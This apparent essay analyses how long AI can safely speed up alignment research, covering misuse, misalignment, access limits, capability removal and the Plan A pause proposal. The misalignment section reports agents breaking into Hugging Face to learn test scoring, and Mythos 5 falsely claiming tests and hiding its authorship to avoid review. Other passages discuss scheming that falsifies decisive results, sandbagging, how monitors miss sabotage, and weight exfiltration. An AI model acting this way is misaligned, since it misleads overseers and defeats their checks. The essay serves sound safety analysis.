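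Some AI research faces similar limits. Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that detect work on building leading language models, such as writing software to train them across many chips, and pass it to a less capable model. It did this because it worried about speeding up other developers who might not have good safeguards. It expects most AI research to continue as before. The safeguards probably wouldn't hinder experiments on small models, like those in Chen and colleagues' study, but they might hinder an outside group that wanted to train a large model to study its alignment.

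How much further companies tighten access depends partly on how much AI helps attackers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

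Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

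This is fairly reassuring about novices using 2025 models, but the danger also depends on how many people try. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and led five times as many people to try, there would be seven times as many successes. The trial could measure only the effect on each attempt's chance of success.

Experts may gain more than novices. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model helped people more the more expertise they already had. In biology, the company judged the model too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. But it thought the model could probably still speed up well-resourced teams working on new biological weapons.

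Anthropic's strongest evidence for this came from an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

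Misuse by a few skilled groups might therefore become catastrophic before misuse by many novices does. Limits on access are least effective against the most powerful of these groups. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it saw no sign that such states were prioritizing this.

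### When restricting access stops helping

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run or modify them. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by *L* months, a company that restricts a dangerous ability keeps it from the public for about *L* months. After that, an attacker can download a model with the same ability.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If a closed model gained the ability in January to help novices make a biological weapon, open-weight models with that lag would have it by about May. That would give governments very little time to prepare, for example by tightening checks on DNA orders.

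Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier differs between skills. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a measured lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Neither figure covers biology, where the lag may matter most.

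The four-month average may also be too short for the best models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so a four-month lag would have meant an open-weight model of the same class in early October. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had not seen one.

Companies can no longer control who has access to older AI abilities. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two weeks before the biology trial ended, scores 150.0 on Epoch's capability index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The difference is well within the margin of error, so anyone can now download a model about as capable as GPT-5. If AI of that level turned out to help novices more than the trial suggests, restricting access to GPT-5 would no longer do much good.

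Open-weight models also tend to refuse less. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested alongside it. The Decoder reports that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, was much worse at hacking than the leading American models but did not refuse to help. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

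This deadline applies to each ability separately. Closed models keep improving, so companies will usually have some newer ability that is still worth restricting. When a deadline passes, a company's own alignment researchers lose nothing. Misuse would end their work only if an attack did enormous damage or provoked a government into stopping them.

### Misalignment and research nobody can trust

Most of the misbehaviour people saw in 2026 was reckless pursuit of a task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to learn how a test would score them. Anthropic reports smaller examples from inside the company. Mythos 5 claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't, announced a security problem based on a test it never ran, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model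 knows it is crossing a line when it acts recklessly.

An AI scheming for power is different because it has a reason to care which conclusions people reach. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 alignment experiments and recklessly misreports 50 of them. A researcher who reruns 60 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false report, and will then know to check the rest. A scheming AI might falsify only the two results that decide whether its successor is safe. The same 60 reruns would have a 12% chance of finding at least one of them.

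A researcher could catch a false report by rerunning the decisive experiments, but this wouldn't catch a badly designed experiment that gives the same misleading answer every time. So recklessness makes experimental research slower and more expensive, while scheming could make it unusable for the most important decisions.

When people can't easily check an AI's research, training can reward the AI for convincing reviewers instead of being right, which might make its work useless even if it isn't scheming. Penalties for cheating may not solve this, and Christiano argues that they sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly.

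Researchers can catch reckless shortcuts by comparing a model's report of its work with the record of what it did. For example, they can easily refute a claim about a test that never ran. Scheming is harder to notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the idea that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once. If monitors had a 10% chance of noticing each attempt, they would have an 88% chance of noticing at least one of 20.

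This argument doesn't work well for an AI that holds back effort on safety research, because there is no separate act for a monitor to notice. Anthropic still expects to prevent a catastrophe from such sandbagging. But sandbagging could waste the window even if it caused no catastrophe during that time. In the formula *w* × *a*/*c*, an AI that put full effort into capabilities and half effort into alignment would halve *a*, and so halve the alignment research done before the upper edge.

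Researchers could check whether an AI is holding back on alignment work by comparing that work with its performance on equally difficult capabilities tasks. A large gap would be a warning sign but not proof, because AI may be worse at alignment for other reasons. Researchers could also train the model briefly on good solutions to alignment problems. If it then improved far more than so little training should allow, it had probably been holding back.

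In an outside review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that such sabotage was unlikely from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and thought several parts of the argument were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR based its confidence in its own conclusion partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. After the attacks of July 2026, such a record would be less reassuring to a reviewer of newer models.

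### Structural disruption and the loss of time, money or permission

Alignment researchers need chips, staff and permission to run very capable models. They could lose any of these even if nobody misuses AI and the AI they work with is not at fault. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan because each risk tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that no developer can create alone.

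Some disruption may have begun. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz noted another weekly rise in computer failures. The explanation for most of them was that AI had overloaded a system or a rushed security patch had crashed it, not that someone had attacked it. Mowshowitz clearly doubts these explanations. If they are true, the failures are a small example of structural harm, since nobody meant to cause them.

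Job losses would probably affect young workers first. Companies can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and the tasks they give juniors are often well defined and easily checked, the kind AI does best. Anthropic's crop exercise suggests that AI could replace a lot of labour, but the exercise involved biologists with doctorates, so it is only indirect evidence about junior jobs.

Unemployment could stop alignment research only indirectly, by turning voters against AI companies. Governments might then tax, restrict or close those companies. This would usually take many months, so it is a greater threat to a window of several years than to one of three to six months.

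Opposition to AI companies is already visible. The same issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter mentions a protest at Anthropic that day and discusses suing AI companies to make them stop. Anthropic's shares were due to go on sale that day too, so the opposition had not cut it off from investors. But a court order could take effect much faster than a change in public opinion.

Governments can act even faster. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, states that Anthropic took Fable 5 down after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. An anonymous post is a weak source for the details. By August, Anthropic was loosening the model's biology safeguards for its users, so the interruption seems to have lasted two months at most.

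The effect on alignment research would depend on what a government prohibited. In an essay that the post quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks. A ban on deployment would take a model away from customers but might leave the company's researchers free to use it. A ban on running the model at all would stop the researchers from using it too. A government could also take over a company and keep its alignment researchers, but move most of its chips to military projects.

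Fear of misuse might lead governments to restrict the wrong models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but does not seem to cover open ones. If the framework became compulsory in that form, it could slow the companies that do much of the alignment research while leaving attackers free to download open models.

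Conflict between states could take away computing power. A state that expected to fall far behind might sabotage a rival's data centres or cut off its supply of chips, and the rival might give its remaining computing power to its armed forces. Anthropic considers a related danger, in which AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between states. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this danger did not yet apply to Mythos 5, partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which makes this reason much weaker.

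Concentration of power could end the window for everyone outside a small group. A company or government that used AI to make its position impossible to challenge would have little reason to let outsiders study its models. Existing restrictions on access are a small step in this direction. Anthropic's staff can use its best model to build leading AI systems, while Fable's safeguards stop customers from doing the same. Anthropic has a safety reason for this restriction, which is far from a seizure of power, but it leaves fewer people able to do research with the best AI.

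### Which is likely to come first

The table compares how each kind of harm would end the window.

| | Trigger | Who loses AI's help | Whether people can reverse it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI gives attackers too much help | The public, including outside researchers | Partly, by giving vetted users access, but nobody can recall published weights | Little measured benefit to novices in 2025, but significant help for well-resourced groups in 2026 |
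| Misalignment | People can no longer trust the AI's work | Everyone who relies on the AI, including its developer | Yes, if they notice in time, but not after a takeover | Reckless attacks and false claims about tests, without a clear bid for power |
| Structural disruption | Governments, rivals or the public stop or redirect the work | Whoever loses permission, money or chips | Often, for an order or a funding cut, but rarely for a war or a seizure of power | A reported US order against Fable 5, protests, and faster AI progress that could unsettle rival states |

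Misuse could end the window first, since the risk of it has already begun to narrow the window for outsiders. Companies now restrict their best models in biology and cybersecurity, and they will probably restrict more as the models improve. Each open-weight release also removes some of the protection from these restrictions, whatever the leading companies do. But a company can keep using a model that it withholds from everyone else, which weakens the argument.

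Unlike misuse, misalignment can directly end the window for a company that keeps its AI to itself. It could also do so without anyone knowing, since an AI that sabotaged its research well would look exactly like a helpful one. But most misalignment people have seen so far is recklessness, which they can catch in experimental work by checking the record and rerunning results. The danger is much greater in conceptual research because they can't check it in either of these ways.

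Structural disruption could come sooner than either, because it needs no further progress in AI. Many single events could cause it, such as a large attack or an order from a frightened government. But a temporary interruption is much less serious than a permanent end. Two months without AI would use up two-thirds of a three-month window, but less than 6% of a three-year one. If the interruption also stopped capabilities research everywhere, it would use up none of the window, because AI would come no closer to being catastrophically dangerous. The worst case would be an order that stopped a careful company while its rivals continued.

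Misuse will probably end the window first for outside researchers, at least for work that requires the most dangerous models. Inside a leading company, the first interruption is more likely to come from a government, but it would be reversible. Misalignment is the most likely cause of a permanent end there, and it would probably affect conceptual research long before anyone had to stop using AI to run experiments.

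## Training models to be strong at alignment research and weak at dangerous tasks

Developers choose what a model learns, so they may be able to change the order in which abilities have arrived so far. They could train a model to be unusually good at alignment research for its general level of ability, so that the window opens at a lower level. They could also make it unusually bad at something dangerous, so that the window closes at a higher level. Either change widens the window without slowing anyone down. But the window closes at the first danger people can't manage, so a model that knows no virology is still too dangerous if nobody can stop it from escaping by hacking.

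### Blocked abilities and absent ones

Restricting what a model will do usually leaves its abilities intact. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so without its extra safeguards Fable could do whatever Mythos can do in biology. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests but still has the skills to carry them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety training often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them.

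Blocking can work well while the developer controls the model, but an attacker can keep trying. If safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing. Filters on customers' requests do nothing about a misaligned AI that uses its knowledge inside the company, unless the company runs them there too.

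If a model lacks a dangerous ability, clever prompts won't bring it out, and someone who steals the weights won't get it. But people can teach a model what it doesn't know, and an AI with internet access might teach itself. So the strength of this protection depends on how much work it takes to restore the ability.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biological threats. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then searched the training data for those terms. A small classifier decided whether to remove each document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed all of these documents, about 8% of the data. The full process used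 less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Their filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. They then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the team had removed. The models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps, while people can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred.

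This is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps isn't many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for longer, but they think good training material would be harder to get. Their own material and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they covered fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

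Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering reduced a model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in programming or general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model knew so little that the result is weak evidence of how well filtering would work on a leading model.

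The Anthropic team also found it is hard to tell in advance how good a filter is. Their most accurate classifier in trials was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when they added it as a second check, the filter stopped reducing dangerous knowledge at all. They suspect this happened because the AI-written documents in their trials didn't resemble real ones.

Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid only the relevant words from the model and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to be dangerous. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered whole documents, it was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth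 of the computing power. When they filtered individual words, it was only as good as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. It then scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and got slightly worse at biology, but not at other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, so they may also work well on much larger ones.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use facts it never learned if somebody supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well too. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, helped. But none of the defenses they tried withstood an attack that combined extra training with a supplied passage.

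They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. This is less reassuring when the user is an agent that can search the internet for days and combine facts from hundreds of papers. Filtering probably protects best against the use of details that are hard to find or rarely written down.

It is hard to know how much companies already filter. In the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI mentions removing harmful material, especially about biosecurity, from the training data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies could do this kind of filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about it (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

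### Unlearning, and how easily training reverses it

Developers have to filter data before training, so a developer that discovers a danger later needs a new training run, which may take too long if the window lasts only months. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In a common method called RMU, they train the model a little more so that dangerous text pushes its internal activity in a random direction, while ordinary text has the same effect as before.

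Ordinary further training can undo most of RMU's effect. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used RMU on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Its score on questions about biological threats fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, and its general knowledge score didn't change. They then gave the model 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, leaving out the life sciences. The biological threats score rose to 78.3%, so only about an eighth of the reduction was left.

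The knowledge came back without anyone trying to recover it because unlearning had mostly suppressed it, in parameters that the model also uses for everything else. Rathi and Radford found that RMU was also much easier to reverse deliberately than their most thorough filtering. In their largest model, reversing RMU took one-thirteenth as much text, and the gap grew with model size.

One possible fix is to train a new model from scratch to imitate the unlearned one. The new model might copy the unlearned model's ignorance without acquiring its hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues that tried this successfully, but only with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

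### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

During training, each batch of examples slightly changes a network's parameters. Gradient routing controls which parameters each example can change, so that knowledge of a particular subject collects in one part of the network. The developer can then remove that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version of this on biology:

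1. They set aside a small part of the network for biology.
2. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only that part changed.
3. When it trained on text that was clearly about something else, they switched the biology part off, so the rest of the network learned to manage without it.
4. After training, they set the biology part to zero.

Text with an uncertain label trained the whole network as usual. This gives gradient routing an advantage over filtering. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it, whereas with gradient routing the document mostly changes the part set aside for its subject, because that part has already begun to specialise.

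After gradient routing removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict data filtering took as many tokens to undo, but it also removed text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient routing made general training 6% less efficient.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) puts virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in separate modules. A developer can turn on any combination, so one training run produces 16 possible models. A company could give its biosecurity team the virology module and run its alignment agents without it. As models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters, removing a module reduced performance more on its subject, while performance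 elsewhere fell only slightly. However, the attacks used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than in the other experiments.

Both of these methods have to start at the beginning of training. Jin and colleagues developed a method called REX that can be applied to a model that has already been trained. The model must be made up of many small networks, called experts, with a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains the router to send dangerous text to them. Removing the new experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its biological threat score from 80.8% to 32.4% and its general knowledge score from 80.1% to 77.2%. After the same further training that had undone RMU, the threat score was still only 42.8%.

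But REX worked less well on another model, Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6% to 55%. Jin and colleagues also kept the new experts attached during the further training and removed them afterwards. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can keep training a model without most of the dangerous knowledge returning, but not how much of it the public version would regain if an outsider downloaded it and trained it on biology.

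*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to behaviour. The model has two sets of extra parameters, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unintended behaviour during training, training updates only the second set on that example. A developer might be able to train a research agent on tasks where it sometimes cheats, then remove the cheating by discarding the second set, if the detector catches enough of it.

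### Adding research skill

Developers can also try to widen the window by making models useful for alignment research at a lower level of general capability. Conceptual research is hard to train for because people disagree about what counts as a good answer. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using research that experts have checked but not published, or testing whether a model can rediscover ideas that developers have removed from its knowledge.

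Data filtering could help developers train models to do alignment research. Suppose a developer removes from the training data every discussion of the idea that an AI might behave well only because it thinks it is being watched. The developer then asks the trained model what could go wrong with a safety test. If the model comes up with the missing idea, it has shown research skill rather than recall. A separate training run for each idea would be far too expensive, but a developer could perhaps confine what the model learns about several ideas to removable modules. There may still be too few good ideas of this kind to train on, so some might be more useful if saved for a final test.

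A model that has learned to choose good alignment experiments will probably choose better capabilities experiments too, and if both kinds of research speed up equally, the gains cancel out. Training on conceptual work therefore widens the window most when the skill is fairly specific to alignment, such as finding the hidden assumption in an argument that a model is safe. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that some of these improvements could do more harm than good by raising other capabilities.

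In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change, an AI that predicts and explains but does not act. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain observations and another that answers questions using those theories. It would give probabilities instead of committing to one theory, and have no goals of its own. A researcher could ask how likely a model is to be scheming, given its test results, and which experiment would be most informative. Bengio also wants to use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the predicted chance of harm is too high.

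This design removes the model's pursuit of goals but leaves its knowledge in place. If it worked, it would protect against an AI that sought power, but not against a person who asked the model how to make a pathogen. Someone could also turn the model into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer, so the developer would still have to guard the weights.

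A Scientist AI couldn't run hundreds of experiments by itself, which is the alignment work that current agents do best. It would be more useful for judgement, which those agents are weak at. Developers could train it partly on forecasts they can check, such as whether a model will still be honest after a certain kind of retraining. But nobody can check a forecast about how a model would behave if it could take over. MIRI would also doubt that an AI can do difficult research without pursuing goals.

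The table shows how well each approach protects against people who use the company's service, people who have the weights, and the AI itself.

| Approach | People using the service | People with the weights | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters on requests | Good, until someone finds a way round them | Very little | Little, unless the company also filters internal use |
| Unlearning | Good at first | Little, because further training restores the knowledge | Little, for the same reason |
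| Filtering the training data | Good, unless they supply the missing facts | Moderate, because restoring the knowledge takes time and good material | Moderate, because the AI could look things up |
| Removable parts | About the same as filtering | Moderate, if they don't also have the removed parts | Moderate, if it can't reattach the parts |
| Scientist AI | None by itself | None, because they could turn it into an agent | Good, if the design works |

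### Whether alignment research needs the dangerous skills

Removing an ability from a model helps only if alignment research can do without it. Alignment researchers rarely need virology, so removing it does little harm to their work. Most of what REX removed along with the dangerous knowledge was also biology or medicine. These subjects make up 15% of the general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in its score. Someone testing language models for deception would not miss that knowledge.

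For the same reason, a biology filter doesn't have to be very accurate. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous. An alignment researcher doesn't need the 56% that was harmless. A hacking filter that inaccurate would remove more than one harmless document about software for every dangerous one, and models learn to program from those harmless documents.

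Cybersecurity seems easy to remove when measured by a written test. Taking out REX's cybersecurity experts lowered Qwen3.5's score on questions about cyberattacks from 46.5% to 28.2%, close to chance, and lowered its general knowledge score by less than one point. But none of the general tests in this comparison measured programming. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and left ordinary code in the main network. These experiments show that developers can remove much of what people have written about hacking, but a model that programs well might still be good at hacking without that knowledge.

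It may not be possible to make a model strong at alignment research but weak at hacking, because the two require some of the same skills. To check whether an agent can cheat a scoring program, for example, an alignment researcher has to look for inputs that make the program do something its author didn't intend. Finding a security flaw in a browser is the same kind of work on a much larger program. A model that couldn't do this work would miss the loopholes that make test results worthless. Removing specialist hacking knowledge from the model might still slow an attacker down, since the model would have to work out known techniques for itself.

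Machine learning is even harder to separate, because alignment and capabilities research use much the same skills. A developer could avoid teaching the AI how to train models across thousands of chips, much as Anthropic already restricts such work in Fable 5. But many ideas for more efficient algorithms start as experiments on small models, so an AI without that knowledge could still drive the software feedback loop.

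Knowledge of deception might seem easier to remove, because much of it is in papers that a filter could find. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest leaving out papers that describe how an AI could scheme, cheat or sabotage its developers' work. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to do those things. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on how much discussion of AI safety, including ways to test and control AI, appears in common training data. O'Brien wants to train models without that material and see how their behaviour changes.

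Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data could be a good idea for models that write software or answer customers' questions, but an AI that designs tests for deception has to know how models deceive. An AI without that knowledge might recognise deception as a subject but be unable to tell a harmless role-play from a real attempt at sabotage. Similarly, Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

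A developer could withhold only the details of its own monitoring from the model, since most alignment research doesn't require them. It could also filter papers on deception out of the training data and supply them when a task needs them, since models trained on filtered data can still use information they are given. The developer could watch those sessions more closely. Withholding information works less well as the AI improves, because an AI that is good at conceptual research could work out for itself how a monitor might fail.

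Filtering training data may be less effective against an inclination to deceive. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. An AI could also learn to deceive because its training rewards results that merely look good, even if it has never read about scheming.

Dividing the work between several models doesn't solve the problem either. One model might know how to program and another might know how models deceive, but they have to share their results to do the research. A customer who could use only one of them would get less help with dangerous tasks, but misaligned models that cooperated would have both skills between them.

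Developers can therefore train a model to do alignment research without detailed knowledge of biological weapons, and probably without detailed knowledge of chemical and nuclear weapons too. This may become more valuable as AI gains research judgement, which could also help it design new pathogens. A filtered model would have the judgement but not the detailed knowledge, although it could recover some of that knowledge by reading. Hacking is the more immediate danger, and filtering out biology does not reduce it. An AI that was good enough at programming, machine learning and the study of deception to do alignment research could also sabotage that research or plant flaws in its successor. Even if a company had filtered the training data carefully, it would have to monitor and contain that AI as closely as any other.

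## Proposals to hold AI capability inside the window

Developers probably can't train away the hacking skills that alignment research needs, but they could stop making AI more capable while they can still contain it. AI would then get no closer to becoming catastrophically dangerous, and it would continue to speed up alignment research.

The best capability level to stop at depends on how much AI helps with research at each level and how dangerous it is. Weaker AI is safer from day to day, but the research takes longer, which gives the agreement behind the hold more time to collapse. The table compares three stopping points using invented figures. It assumes that alignment needs 40 more years' worth of research and that half of all collapses end in catastrophe.

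| AI's ability during the hold | Research speed-up | Yearly risk from the AI | Length of hold | Total risk if the agreement has a 5% yearly chance of collapse | Total risk if that chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful assistant | 2 times | 0.1% | 20 years | 33% | 3% |
| Top human expert | 10 times | 1% | 4 years | 13% | 4% |
| Well beyond experts | 30 times | 10% | 16 months | 16% | 13% |

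The middle stop is safest if the agreement is fragile, but the earliest stop is slightly safer if the agreement is very durable. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about where to stop because they disagree about how durable a political agreement would be.

### Plan A step by step

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. With it, events go roughly as follows:

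1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to let each other see what their AI data centres are doing. They halt AI development for about six months while they set up the means to check.
2. Companies start training new models again at a limited pace. The two governments set a ceiling on AI ability and raise it at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the top human experts, and put vast numbers of copies to work on alignment.
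4. Once they are confident that they have solved alignment, they allow superintelligence. This happens in 2040 in the scenario, but they could wait longer.

Companies would also have to publish nearly all their research. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, separates data centres that train models from those that serve customers. Customers would keep their privacy, but anyone could see the code and experiments in the training centres, and could buy computing power there to run their own tests. The aim is for outside experts to catch mistakes in a company's safety case, its argument that a model is safe. The plan also predicts that companies would spend less on risky new methods if their rivals could copy them at once.

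The weights would stay secret, and to prevent theft the training centres would send out only about a megabyte of data a second. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, claims in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing a model this way would take decades. But a megabyte a second is about 32 terabytes a year, so a thief using the whole connection could copy out a ten-terabyte model in under four months. The protection therefore depends heavily on people noticing unusual traffic, which the plan makes easier by publishing a copy of everything that leaves.

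In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee says total transparency would be very hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the US would have to give up much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system of outside auditors. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo agrees that transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. But he doesn't trust occasional audits, because a company could break the rules between visits or mislead a few overworked inspectors.

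The scenario's dates may also be too late. Kokotajlo's median forecast in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal begins. His team has since moved its forecasts earlier. He now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, partly because a breakthrough could happen during negotiations.

### Why stop at the level of top human experts

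Kokotajlo thinks AI at this level would be weak enough to control with fairly ordinary techniques, but strong enough to transform the economy and do alignment research. His plan does not assume the AI would be fully aligned. Developers would keep it in guarded data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch it, and pay people to look for ways it could escape. They would use its early work to make the next AIs more honest, then give those AIs harder alignment problems. Eventually the AIs might design systems simple enough for people to prove things about.

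Holding AI capability inside the window would allow far more research than people could do alone. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of purely human work would be enough to solve alignment, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could solve it in a few years.

Human-level AI might be less safe than the name suggests. AI that matches the best experts at nearly everything would be far better than them at whatever it learns most easily. Models can already break into simulated networks reliably but are still poor at open-ended research. By the time their research judgement matches a top expert's, they might be far better at hacking than any human. A safe limit on capability would have to be based on the AI's most dangerous skill, even if its weakest research skills were still below expert level.

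In the discussion below the plan's announcement, AI Futures Project accepts that if people could not control top-expert AI, they would have to stop at whatever lower level they could control. The hold might then start before AI could do the conceptual research it was meant to do.

### Tracing chips and finding secret projects

Each government would need to know where nearly all of the other's AI chips were. Only a few companies design and make these chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. They could find most existing ones in huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. Alexander reports the project's estimate that these methods would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The technology for checking what the chips are doing would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars,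 and expects it to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also describes workable ways to verify agreements on AI. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons that use AI, but Plan A mostly avoids these obstacles because it concentrates on large data centres.

Some chips would still escape. The scenario's supplement on secret projects, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, describes a case in which China diverts chips for a year before the deal. It gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could obtain without giving the US unambiguous evidence of cheating. The supplement also notes differing intuitions within the team and substantial remaining uncertainty.

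The scenario includes a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station, with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. A commenter was baffled that the secret project would need more than ten years to do what the open projects were about to do in one. The authors replied that the world would have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by then, with around half used for AI research.

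*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives another estimate that helps to check this reply. Its best guess is that cutting computing power tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The leading open developer might have had 20 million H100s, 40 times as many as the secret project. If the rule holds over so large a gap, a year of that developer's progress would take the secret project about 18 years, or between 7 and 28 years using the interval. "Over a decade" is therefore a reasonable reading of Plan A's own assumptions, though 7 years would be too short for a long hold.

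Published research would help the secret project catch up. The transparency supplement gives a rough guess that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects if companies published nearly everything. The figure falls to 47% if inspectors filter what leaves the training centres, and to 14% if researchers have to stay inside. The supplement still favours full publication, on the grounds that bad decisions by regulators are a greater worry than secret projects. To limit the damage, it proposes slowing work on algorithms and letting AI improve mainly through more chips, which a secret project can't copy.

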